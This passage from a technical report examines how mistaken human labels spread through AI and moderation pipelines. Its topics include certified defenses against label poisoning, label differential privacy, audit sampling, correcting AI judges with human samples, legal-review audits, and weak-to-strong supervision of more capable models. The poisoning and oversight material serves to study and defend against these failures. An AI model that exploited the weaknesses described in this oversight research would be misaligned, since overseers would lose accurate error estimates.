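| 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

With 1,000 models, each learned from only 50 labels and was 75.8% accurate on its own, but their vote was 89.0% accurate. Without the shared features, a version of the method designed for a broader range of attacks was 70.2% accurate with 50 models and 44.5% accurate with 1,000.

The guarantee counts training labels and assumes that no item appears twice. If software has copied one human label to 20 near-duplicates and the copies fall into different parts, a single mistake could change up to 21 votes, more than enough to reverse the 40–11 result. Keeping all the copies of a label in one part restores the limit of one vote, but this again requires provenance. The vote also does not protect against a mistake that many labellers share, since every part of the data will contain it.

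Large numbers of models may be unnecessary. Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one wrong label always changes a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how many labels would have to change to alter each model's vote. On CIFAR-10, their guarantee covered a median of 219 wrong labels with 10 models, compared with 173 with 1,000. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than a group of voting models.

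This fits the kernel example, in which a label with many independent neighbours had little effect. The models in these results used settings that stop them from following individual labels closely, which can reduce accuracy on rare items. The calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues offer an approximation for the finite networks developers use.

### Label differential privacy

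Researchers developed label differential privacy to keep people's labels secret, but it also limits how much any one label can affect the trained model. It guarantees that changing one label multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most *e*^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives a stricter limit. If a model has a 1% chance of learning some bad behaviour when a label is correct, and *ε* is 1, that chance is at most about 2.7% when the label is wrong.

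The standard way to achieve this for preference labels, according to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), is randomised response, in which software deliberately flips some labels at random. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the chance of a flip as

1 / (*e*^*ε* + 1)

The last column of the table gives the estimated cost of a simple task, measuring which of two answers people prefer when opinion is almost evenly divided.

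| *ε* | Labels flipped on purpose | Largest factor by which one label can change a probability | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 1.6 | 16.7 times as many |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.7 | 4.7 times as many |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.4 | 1.7 times as many |
| 4 | 1.8% | 54.6 | 1.1 times as many |

A strict limit therefore adds many more wrong labels than careful annotators would produce. The added errors are random, so a large dataset can average them out, while the original mistake becomes much less able to decide an outcome alone. In a small dataset, the added errors are likely to outweigh this benefit. An *ε* of 4, at the other end of the table, adds few wrong labels but allows a 1% risk to rise to 55%.

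Copying weakens this guarantee too. If software copies a label to ten other items and then randomises all 11 labels separately, the limit for the human label rises from *e*^*ε* to *e*^(11*ε*), or from 2.7 to about 60,000 when *ε* is 1. Randomising the human label before copying it keeps the limit at *e*^*ε*, but the software then also copies every label it flipped on purpose.

A labeller may also make the same mistake on many items. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines a stronger privacy guarantee that limits the combined effect of all of one person's labels. This would limit the effect of a labeller's repeated mistakes as well as isolated ones, but it generally requires more noise for the same *ε*.

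## Auditing by sample when errors come in blocks

Auditors check a random sample of a pipeline's output to estimate how much of it is wrong. They may want to know the share of wrong labels, the share of wrong decisions, or whether any single mistake has spread widely. Each of these needs a different sample, because a few labels can decide a large part of the output.

Suppose again that 10,000 human labels determine the decisions on 10 million items, and that one wrong label determines 10,000 of those decisions, or 0.1%. If auditors check 300 random decisions, they have a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of including at least one of its mistakes. They need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If they instead check 300 of the 10,000 labels at random, they have a 3% chance of finding the wrong one, however many items it affects.

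| Items the wrong label decides | Chance of finding it in 300 random labels | Chance of finding it in 300 random decisions | Random decisions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.3% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 95% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | almost 100% | 29 |

These figures assume that auditors recognise the mistake when they see it.

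A random sample of labels is still the right way to estimate the share of wrong labels, for example to judge how well reviewers are trained. But it can give a badly misleading estimate of the share of wrong decisions. In the earlier example where one label decided a tenth of all items, a random sample of 300 labels would miss that label 97% of the time. Auditors could then report an error rate of about 1% when 10.9% of decisions were wrong.

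An output can contain errors even when a sample of it has none. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a guide for lawyers by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, calls this the rule of three. If 300 randomly chosen decisions are all correct, an auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all decisions are wrong. In an output of 10 million decisions, that still allows 100,000 wrong ones, which could come from 100 mistaken labels of average reach or from a single mistaken label.

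### Sampling by reach and by severity

If the pipeline records which label each decision depends on, auditors can sample labels in proportion to their reach, the number of decisions each label affects. A label with a reach of 10,000 is then 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with a reach of 100. Drawing random decisions and tracing each one back to its label has the same effect. The share of wrong labels in this sample estimates the share of all decisions that depend on a wrong label. To estimate the share of all labels that are wrong from the same sample, auditors have to weight each sampled label by 1 divided by its reach.

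Auditors can also check every label that decides more than a certain number of items and sample the rest. If 50 labels each decide more than 20,000 items, reviewing all 50 takes much less work than drawing enough random decisions to be fairly sure of covering each one. But checking labels won't reveal where the software applied a correct label to the wrong item, such as a newspaper's copy of a doctored photograph, so auditors also need to check some of the decisions.

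Rare but serious decisions need a sample of their own. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million decisions close someone's account. A random sample of 3,000 decisions will contain three closures on average, and about one in 20 of these samples will contain none. Auditors can instead treat closures as a separate group, or stratum, and draw 300 of them along with 2,700 other decisions.

The overall error rate is then a weighted average, Σ*W*ₕ*p*ₕ, where *W*ₕ is a stratum's share of all decisions and *p*ₕ is the error rate found in it. If 15 of the 300 sampled closures are wrong (5%) and 27 of the 2,700 other sampled decisions are wrong (1%), the overall rate is 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 1%, or about 1.0%. Pooling the two samples would give 42 errors in 3,000, or 1.4%, which is too high because closures make up a tenth of the sample but only a thousandth of all decisions.

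### The design effect

It is often convenient to check decisions in groups, for example by choosing 100 labels and looking at 20 decisions under each. If a wrong label makes all 20 wrong, the auditor learns nothing from the last 19. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*m* is the number of checked decisions per label. The correlation *ρ* is 1 if decisions under the same label are always right or wrong together, and 0 if they are independent. Dividing the total number of checked decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information. The table shows this for 2,000 checked decisions, with 20 per label and a true error rate of 5%.

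| Correlation *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions | Margin of error (95% confidence, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 690 | ±1.6 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 190 | ±3.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | ±4.3 |

With full correlation, the rule of three also has to use the effective sample size of 100 instead of 2,000. An auditor who finds no errors can then rule out only error rates above 3%, rather than all rates above 0.15%.

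Auditors can avoid the problem by checking one decision under each of 2,000 labels, because the design effect is 1 whenever *m* is 1. They also need no correction if they draw a simple random sample from all 10 million decisions and only want the error rate for those decisions. Predicting next year's rate is harder, because next year's decisions will depend on new labels, and one widely copied mistake could change the rate considerably.

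### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

An AI judge can check far more decisions than people can, but its own mistakes distort the result. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small human sample to measure that distortion and subtract it:

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the small sample

Suppose an AI judge flags decisions that look wrong. If 5% of decisions are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, it flags 7.8% of 100,000 decisions. People then check another 1,000 decisions and find that 50 are wrong. The judge flagged 40 of those 50 and 38 correct decisions, for a total of 78. That is 28 more than the number that are wrong, or 2.8 percentage points too many. Subtracting 2.8 from 7.8 gives the true rate of 5.0%.

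Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared PPI with the Rogan–Gladen formula, an older correction from medical testing:

estimate = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *p* is the share of all decisions that the judge flags, *s* is the share of wrong decisions it flags, and *f* is the share of right decisions it flags. In the example, the result is (7.8% − 4%) / (80% − 4%), which is also 5%. They proved that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples. PPI++, a refinement, reduces the judge's contribution when the judge is weak. The next table applies their variance formulas to the example and to a better judge, which flags 95% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones.

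| Method | Average estimate and margin, weaker judge | Average estimate and margin, better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 100,000 decisions | 7.8% ± 0.2 | 5.7% ± 0.1 |
| People alone, 1,000 decisions | 5.0% ± 1.4 | 5.0% ± 1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% ± 1.7 | 5.0% ± 0.7 |
| PPI | 5.0% ± 1.4 | 5.0% ± 0.7 |
| PPI++ | 5.0% ± 1.1 | 5.0% ± 0.6 |

With the weaker judge, plain PPI is no more precise than the 1,000 human checks alone, because when errors are rare, even a small share of false flags adds a lot of noise. PPI++ is about as precise as 1,600 human checks when it uses the weaker judge and 4,400 when it uses the better one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) narrows the margin of error in another way, by choosing how many human checks to assign to each type of response.

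All these methods treat the human verdicts as correct. If 5% of decisions are wrong and reviewers misjudge a random 2% of all decisions, they will call about 6.8% wrong, and the corrected estimate will also be about 6.8%. Mistakes in the two directions do not cancel out, because there are 19 correct decisions to misjudge for every wrong one.

Auditors can miss errors if they misread a rule in the same way as the original labellers. They might recognise only three of every five wrong decisions, for example, which would give an estimated error rate of 3% instead of 5%. A larger human sample would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate. If the judge's prompt contained the same mistaken example, the judge and the auditors would agree on those cases, and the correction would not reveal the problem.

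Auditors can also mislabel decisions. One wrong verdict in a sample of 1,000 shifts the PPI estimate by 0.1 percentage points, or 10,000 decisions in an output of 10 million.

Reusing an old human sample is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when auditors measure a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and apply the correction to another's. The quantity *s* − *f* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is guessing. (Fiedler's judge marks correct answers, not wrong decisions, but the quantity is the same.) On biology questions, one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction divides any mismatch between the models by *s* − *f*, so a weak judge magnifies it. In one biology comparison, the shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high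 confidence. A platform that corrected this year's judge with last year's human sample could make a similar mistake if the content had changed.

The human checks must also use the same unit as the final figure. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that standard PPI cannot handle human judgments of single documents when the score describes a whole search query, and proposes a version that can. Auditors who checked individual decisions but wanted the share of wrong labels would face a similar mismatch.

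### The audit of the NCMEC hash list

In late 2023, the contractor Concentrix audited every entry, rather than a sample, in the list of child sexual abuse hashes that NCMEC shares with technology companies. Concentrix (2024) reports that its moderators examined 538,922 files (325,885 videos and 213,037 images). Each file had two separate reviews against the federal definition of child pornography.

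The moderators recorded 59 exceptions. They judged that 55 files, including five that were cartoons or anime, did not meet the legal definition. Two videos were damaged and would not play, and in two other files they could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 from the list in less than five business days.

A random sample of 300 files would probably have missed these entries, because the chance of including any of the 59 is about 3%. Auditors would need to sample about 27,000 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking every file was expensive, though. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), Concentrix donated the audit, which was worth $300,000, or about 56 cents per file.

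A full check removes sampling error but not the moderators' mistakes. NCMEC says it adds an image only after three reviews, so most clear errors should have been caught before the audit. The moderators used NCMEC's review system and protocols and were asked to agree or disagree with its assessment, so they knew that NCMEC staff had already classified every file as abuse material. Concentrix does not report mixing in files known to be harmless, a test that would have shown how often its moderators accepted a wrong entry.

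The moderators also worked fast. Concentrix hired nine of them, and the audit lasted eight weeks. If they did all the reviews in eight-hour days, each completed about 3,000 a day. They spent 40% to 65% of their time on reviews, or roughly four to six seconds per file. That may be enough for most of this material, but it is very little for judging whether someone in a video is 17 or 18.

The audit's main result was that 99.99% of the files met the definition, but this does not show what share of matches were correct. Concentrix did not report how many uploads each of the 59 wrong entries had matched. If the whole list had produced 10 million matches and one wrong entry had produced 100,000 of them, that entry alone would have made 1% of the matches wrong. If none of the 59 had ever matched an upload, they would have done no harm. To measure their effect, NCMEC would need match counts for each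 hash from the companies that use the list. An audit of entries also cannot measure false matches between different pictures.

### Appeals as a sample

Appeals are useful as an alarm, but they do not form a random sample of decisions. Users choose whether to appeal, and they are presumably more likely to do so when they think the platform is wrong. If a share *π* of removals is wrong, and users appeal a share *a* of the wrong removals and *b* of the correct ones, then the share of appeals that should succeed is

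*πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*)

Suppose 1% of removals are wrong, and users appeal 10% of those and 0.5% of the correct ones. About 17% of appeals should succeed, which is 17 times the error rate. But if 5% of removals are wrong, and users appeal about 2% of those and still 0.5% of the correct ones, the success rate is also about 17%. Readers therefore learn little about a platform's error rate if it publishes only its appeal success rate. A single label can also largely determine the success rate, as it would if the 215 appeals over the Colombian police cartoon made up most of the appeals for a bank.

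Platforms can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of removals that nobody appealed. With a million removals and the first set of rates, users would appeal 5,950, of which 1,000 would be wrong. The other 994,050 would include 9,000 more wrong removals. A random sample of 3,000 unappealed removals would contain about 27 errors, enough to estimate that total of 9,000 to within about 3,400. To estimate how many posts it had wrongly left up, the platform would need a separate sample of those posts.

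### Audits in legal document review

In many lawsuits, each side must hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those that answer the other side's requests. When there are millions of documents, people label some as responsive or not, and a model trained on those labels ranks the rest.

Software also copies codes directly from one document to another. Reveal's *Tagging Propagation* describes a setting that extends a reviewer's tag to near-duplicates, with an adjustable similarity threshold of about 80%. The patent *Document classification and characterization* covers giving whole stacks of similar documents the same code and includes a step for confirming those decisions. Relativity's *Applying propagation to documents* describes a system in which codes spread to an email's attachments and duplicates but not to duplicates of the attachments, which limits how far a mistake spreads.

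Copying can also weaken the records that auditors rely on. According to *Propagate coding post-import*, another Relativity tool logs copied codes as ordinary updates under a service account, and users cannot undo the changes. The log entry would show an auditor that software had changed the code, but not which reviewer's decision it had copied.

The most common audit, called an elusion test, samples only the documents that the model ranked low and nobody read. It misses responsive documents that a reviewer read and wrongly coded as not responsive. In 2018, a US federal court ordered a more thorough audit in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, using a random sample of 500 documents that reviewers had coded responsive, 500 they had coded not responsive and 2,000 they had never read. An expert then coded all 3,000 in one mixed set, without seeing the earlier codes or which group each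 document came from.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Coded not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

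An auditor who checks only the discard pile treats all 250,000 responsive codes as correct and adds only the 80,000 missed documents in the last row. The auditor then estimates recall, the share of responsive documents found, as 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Counting all three groups gives a recall of 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

Real reviews show similar gaps. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested a commercial tool in an Irish lawsuit, with barristers coding the documents. For six topics, they compared a blind sample from all groups with a sample from the discard pile. The original reviewer coded the discard sample first, and then an independent reviewer coded it.

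| Topic | Recall, blind sample from all groups | Recall, discard pile, original reviewer | Recall, discard pile, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical provisions | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| Claims handling | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| Audit work | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| Dealings with a related company | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| Financing and guarantees | 55% | 91% | 40% |

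The original reviewers' tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 points on five of the six topics and understated it by 14 on the sixth, underwriting and pricing. The independent reviewer's tests still overstated recall on four of those five topics, probably because the main fault was in which documents the test sampled. The last two rows also show how much results can depend on who codes a sample. Two of the researchers, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, had developed a competing tool that did better in the study, and Grossman had drafted the *Broiler Chicken* order as the court's special master. But a later study by the law firm Redgrave found the same problem. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a sample of the discard pile put a 24-person team's recall at 100%, while a random sample of all 45,004 documents put it at 64%.

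The second figure is uncertain because recall depends only on the documents the expert coded responsive, and there were just 73 of these in the random sample of 1,000. The margin of error is about 11 points either way. After seeing an AI tool's reasoning on documents he had coded not responsive, the expert also changed ten of those codes to responsive, so by his own later judgment he had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents. Cameron notes that no second expert checked whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

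Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for Relativity, recommend a similar second review. Auditors first code the sample blind, then review any conflicts with the original codes and log every change. The log matters because auditors who can see the original code may defer to it, and a wrong label could then survive the audit.

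## Oversight that relies on few labels

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on more work, or harder work, than people can check directly. Its designers expect to have few human labels because reliable ones are expensive. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, give the example of training a model to recognise security flaws in AI-written software. Experts would need a long time to label such code reliably, especially if the flaws were subtle and unlike known ones. They would also miss some flaws, and probably more as the code became harder to follow.

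Researchers disagree about how much harm such mistakes do. Optimists argue that a capable model learned what a security flaw is during its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which of its concepts the developers want. Pessimists argue that training pushes the model to match the labels, so it will learn any mistake that follows a pattern.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with two language models. A small model (the teacher) labelled the training data, and a larger one (the student) trained on those labels. The teacher represented a fallible human supervisor, and the student an AI system more capable than its supervisors. According to Mallen and Belrose, the labels were often less than 90% accurate, yet the student could become more accurate than its teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization and often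 measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is 70% accurate, the student trained on its labels reaches 84%, and correct labels would have taken the student to 90%, then the student has gained 14 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 70%. A PGR of 100% would mean that the teacher's wrong labels didn't lower the student's accuracy at all.

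The best evidence for the optimists is that a capable model needs few labels. Mallen and Belrose trained GPT-4o-mini on ten correctly labelled examples from a yes-or-no version of MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and it reached 92% accuracy. Ten examples cannot teach that much, so the model must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed to answer.

Theoretical work helps distinguish the errors a student corrects from those it copies. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. For example, suppose we measure squared error on four identical training items whose true value is 0, and each of the teacher's labels is wrong by 1. The student cannot tell the items apart, so it gives all four the average of the teacher's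 labels.

| Teacher's labels | Student's answer | Teacher's mean squared error | Mean squared disagreement | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1, +1, +1, −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The student improves on its teacher only by failing to reproduce some of the teacher's errors. It can't reproduce errors that vary between identical items, but it copies a consistent error exactly. A large network trained for long enough can also fit many scattered errors, so *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* advises against training too long on weak labels.

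Real students and teachers also differ in what they can represent. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the two models' internal representations to estimate what the student could learn but the teacher could not. In tests that included 52 language models, this measure predicted trends in the students' performance without labels. The theory also implies that a student can correct certain errors even when it overfits its training labels.

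Systematic errors are harder to correct. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent theory in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own framework, that brief training on biased weak labels would not lead to the right answer even with unlimited data. Mixing those labels with data from another biased source generally doesn't fix this either.

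A few labels that repeat the same mistake could outweigh a model's strong initial preference for the correct rule. Suppose a model is choosing between the correct rule about posts that support criminals and a version that also counts one harmless style of cartoon as support. It starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the correct rule, and assumes that 10% of labels are wrong at random. Each cartoon that reviewers have misread then favours the mistaken rule by nine to one. Seven such cartoons are enough to reverse the model's preference, because 9⁷ is about 4.8 million. If one labelled post in ten is a misread cartoon, this takes about 70 labels, and further labels from the same reviewers will make the model more certain of the wrong rule. Neural networks don't weigh rules this explicitly, but training pushes them in the same direction.

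In experiments on maths problems, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that strong models overfitted their weak teachers' wrong labels (*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*). Filtering out the wrong labels could also lower the quality of the remaining questions, which left the strong models worse at hard ones. Discarding doubtful labels has this problem in general, because people and models make more mistakes on hard items. A two-stage method that improved both the labels and the questions raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), to as much as 100% for some models.

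These results may not carry over to human supervisors. A small model often errs because it lacks knowledge that the large model has, while a person's mistake may be a common misconception that the large model also learned from human writing. Zhu and Kang's test on database queries is closer to human supervision because it used mistakes that people had made in ordinary work, and these lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. The optimistic view is therefore most convincing when errors are scattered and the model already knows the subject well.

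### More labels or better labels

Suppose a platform can collect 9,000 human judgments, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. It could label 9,000 items once each, or label 3,000 items three times each and take the majority vote. If reviewers err independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. But if the labels have to decide 9 million items, each majority label decides 3,000 of them, compared with 1,000 for each single label, so a wrong majority label can affect three times as many items.

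| How reviewers err | Wrong labels, 9,000 single | Wrong labels, 3,000 majority | Wrong decisions, single | Wrong decisions, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 900 | 84 | 900,000 | 252,000 |
| Half of each reviewer's errors are shared by all | 900 | 173 | 900,000 | 519,000 |
| All errors are shared | 900 | 300 | 900,000 | 900,000 |

Majority voting never does worse than single labels in this table, but the table leaves out the errors added by applying each label to more items. Suppose that when a label covers 1,000 items, 5% of them have the opposite right answer from the labelled item. Single labels then give a total error rate of 14%. Majority labels each cover more items, so this 5% share may rise. If reviewers err independently, majority labels still do better as long as the share stays below about 12%. If reviewers share all their errors, majority labels do worse as soon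 as the share rises above 5%.

A trained classifier changes the comparison because it can average labels across similar items. If three similar items have one independent label each, the average is also wrong 2.8% of the time, and the classifier has learned from three items instead of one. Single labels are therefore better for a classifier when errors are scattered and each kind of item is common. Repeated labels are better for a bank, for fixed examples in an AI judge's prompt and for rare items, because there are no similar items to outweigh a mistake.

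The platform can also save judgments by calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. If each reviewer independently errs on 10% of items, the first two disagree on 18%, so 9,000 judgments cover about 4,100 items instead of 3,000, and the error rate is still 2.8%.

Mallen and Belrose tested a similar choice. They priced poor labels at a tenth of the price of good ones. A small language model produced the poor labels, and the good ones were the datasets' own answers. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on poor labels and then on good ones. The table gives the best average accuracy across three yes-or-no tasks for each budget. The last column is calculated from the published shares of labels, which are rounded.

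| Budget (price of a good label = 1) | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were poor | Share of budget spent on poor labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With a small budget, the model gained most from having many labels, even poor ones, because most of them were still correct. Once it had learned nearly all it could from poor labels, buying good ones helped more. Between those extremes, a mix of the two worked best.

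Adding two labelled examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points on the same budget. The quality of those examples hardly mattered, but accuracy depended substantially on the quality of the training labels. Bodner found that wrong examples could do considerable harm, but the software in those tests retrieved examples similar to the case being judged.

Label quality seems to matter more, relative to quantity, for more capable models. Training on 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but it elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. But if a developer needs only ten labels, a single mistake is a tenth of the training data. Mallen and Belrose did not test whether the same pattern holds when a model has to be more than 99% accurate, as it might for rare but dangerous failures. They also used a model's mistakes as the poor labels, so their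 prices and thresholds can't be applied directly to a choice between ordinary reviewers and experts.

### Choosing which items to label

Active selection means using a small labelling budget on the items that seem most useful. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks items where the model's probability is closest to 50%. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, accuracy at a budget of 257 was 79% with uncertainty sampling and 77% without it, which is within the margin of error, and there was no difference at 1,025.

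Choosing which problems to label by how much a model's attempts varied also did poorly in reinforcement learning. Wang, Lu and colleagues used correct answers for the fifth of maths problems with the most variation, and majority-vote labels for the others. The three models scored 22.5%, 31.5% and 36.9%, about the same as when the researchers chose the problems at random.

How much a model's answers to a problem vary is a poor guide to how much damage a wrong label does. Suppose six of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and two give the right one. The gap between the advantages under the true label and those under the majority-vote label is then 5.66, the largest possible for eight attempts. In the simplest case that Wang, Lu and colleagues analysed, the wrong label trains the model in exactly the opposite direction from the right one. If all eight answers differ, the model seems more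 uncertain, but the gap is at most about 4.3.

Their method, CARE, therefore selects problems in two steps:

1. A small classifier estimates the chance that the majority answer is correct, using the split between answers, their lengths and the model's internal activity. CARE keeps the majority-vote labels it considers most reliable and gives more weight to those with higher estimates.
2. For the remaining problems, another classifier estimates how many of the minority answers are correct, which determines the expected gap. CARE buys true answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps and drops the others from training.

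In the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, 25% of problems kept their majority-vote label, 20% received a true answer and 55% were dropped. In this setting, CARE recovered more than half of what the model lost by training on majority votes instead of true answers. The smallest model performed as well as it did under full supervision when CARE used true answers for 40% of the problems. Removing either the reliable majority-vote labels or the second classifier made the results worse.

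CARE assumes the answers it collects are correct. That is reasonable for maths problems with known solutions, but human labels may be least reliable on the items active selection tends to pick. Chew and colleagues' fitted model puts annotators' error rate at about 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. At those rates, if one item in ten is ambiguous, about 9% of the labels in a random selection are wrong. If active selection raises the ambiguous share to 60%, the error rate rises to about 23%.

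These labels may also have the most influence. CARE requests an answer where it predicts the answer will change training most, and a wrong one could reward the mistake it was meant to correct. The requested answers also train CARE's two classifiers, so an error could affect which labels the system later treats as reliable.

Extra reviewers help less with ambiguous items. A majority vote of three independent reviewers reduces a 6% error rate to 1%, but a 35% rate only to 28%. Asking the original labeller to look again may not help either. Chew and colleagues analysed a check in which annotators reviewed their own labels and explanations two months later, without seeing who had written them. The odds that annotators rejected their own label were about a third lower for ambiguous items than for clear ones, even though their labels on ambiguous items differed from the consensus far more often.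 Annotators had apparently settled on different readings, which a second look did not change. Letting reviewers mark an item "ambiguous" and refer it to whoever wrote the rule would be more useful than adding another vote.

### Labels that experts dispute

Items are hardest to label when experts disagree and nobody can look up the answer. One such task is choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied in *TASTE*. They asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

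The work took about 90 hours of researchers' time. After strict filtering, it produced a benchmark of 92 pairs, so each pair took roughly one hour.

Baig and colleagues tested each label's quality by comparing it with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Labeller's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
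|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All labels | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve the labels as a whole. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and were still strongly confident, and that result comes from 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident labels and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other researchers would match the final labels 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

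The best model tested in *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Most of the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Scores based on so few labels have a margin of about 10 points either way, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. Still, strong results on other tasks evidently did not guarantee agreement with the researchers who gave the labels. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers behind it accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

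When a model and a label disagree on this benchmark, the label could easily be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the labels and the outside researchers are equally accurate and err independently. Since they agree 77% of the time, each would be right about 87% of the time. About 12 of the 92 labels would then be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only about 87%. If Fable 5's errors were also independent, the label would be wrong in about one in five cases where the two disagree.

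Many pairs may have no single right answer. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about relevant earlier research. Further reading could resolve these disagreements. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views on what makes research valuable. A model trained on such labels would learn these researchers' expectations and values along with their expertise.

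Models given some of the human judgments as examples showed a hint of this. The examples helped only some models, and the models' explanations often relied on simple shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The models also had systematic faults of their own. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

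Agreement between models doesn't show which label is right. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a team of professional annotators separately labelled 90 items from research abstracts. Their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading models from different companies scored 0.60 with each other, but no model agreed with either human source well enough to count as reliable. A developer who checked only whether the models agreed would have thought the labels were much more reliable than they were.

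A better check is to see whether a conclusion holds under different labels. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise unsound research proposals, first using labels derived from a machine learning conference and then using new labels from experts who read only the proposals. On the same 327 proposals, models approved 65.3% of those labelled unsound in the conference set and 64.8% of those the experts labelled unsound. Mistakes in one set of labels are therefore unlikely to explain the models' leniency.

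### Spending a small label budget

Extra reviews prevent the most wrong decisions when they go to the labels that decide the most items. Suppose 7,000 labels decide 9 million items, with 1,000 labels deciding 4,500 items each and the other 6,000 deciding 750 each. Every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the platform can collect 2,000 extra judgments, enough to give 1,000 labels a majority vote among three independent reviewers.

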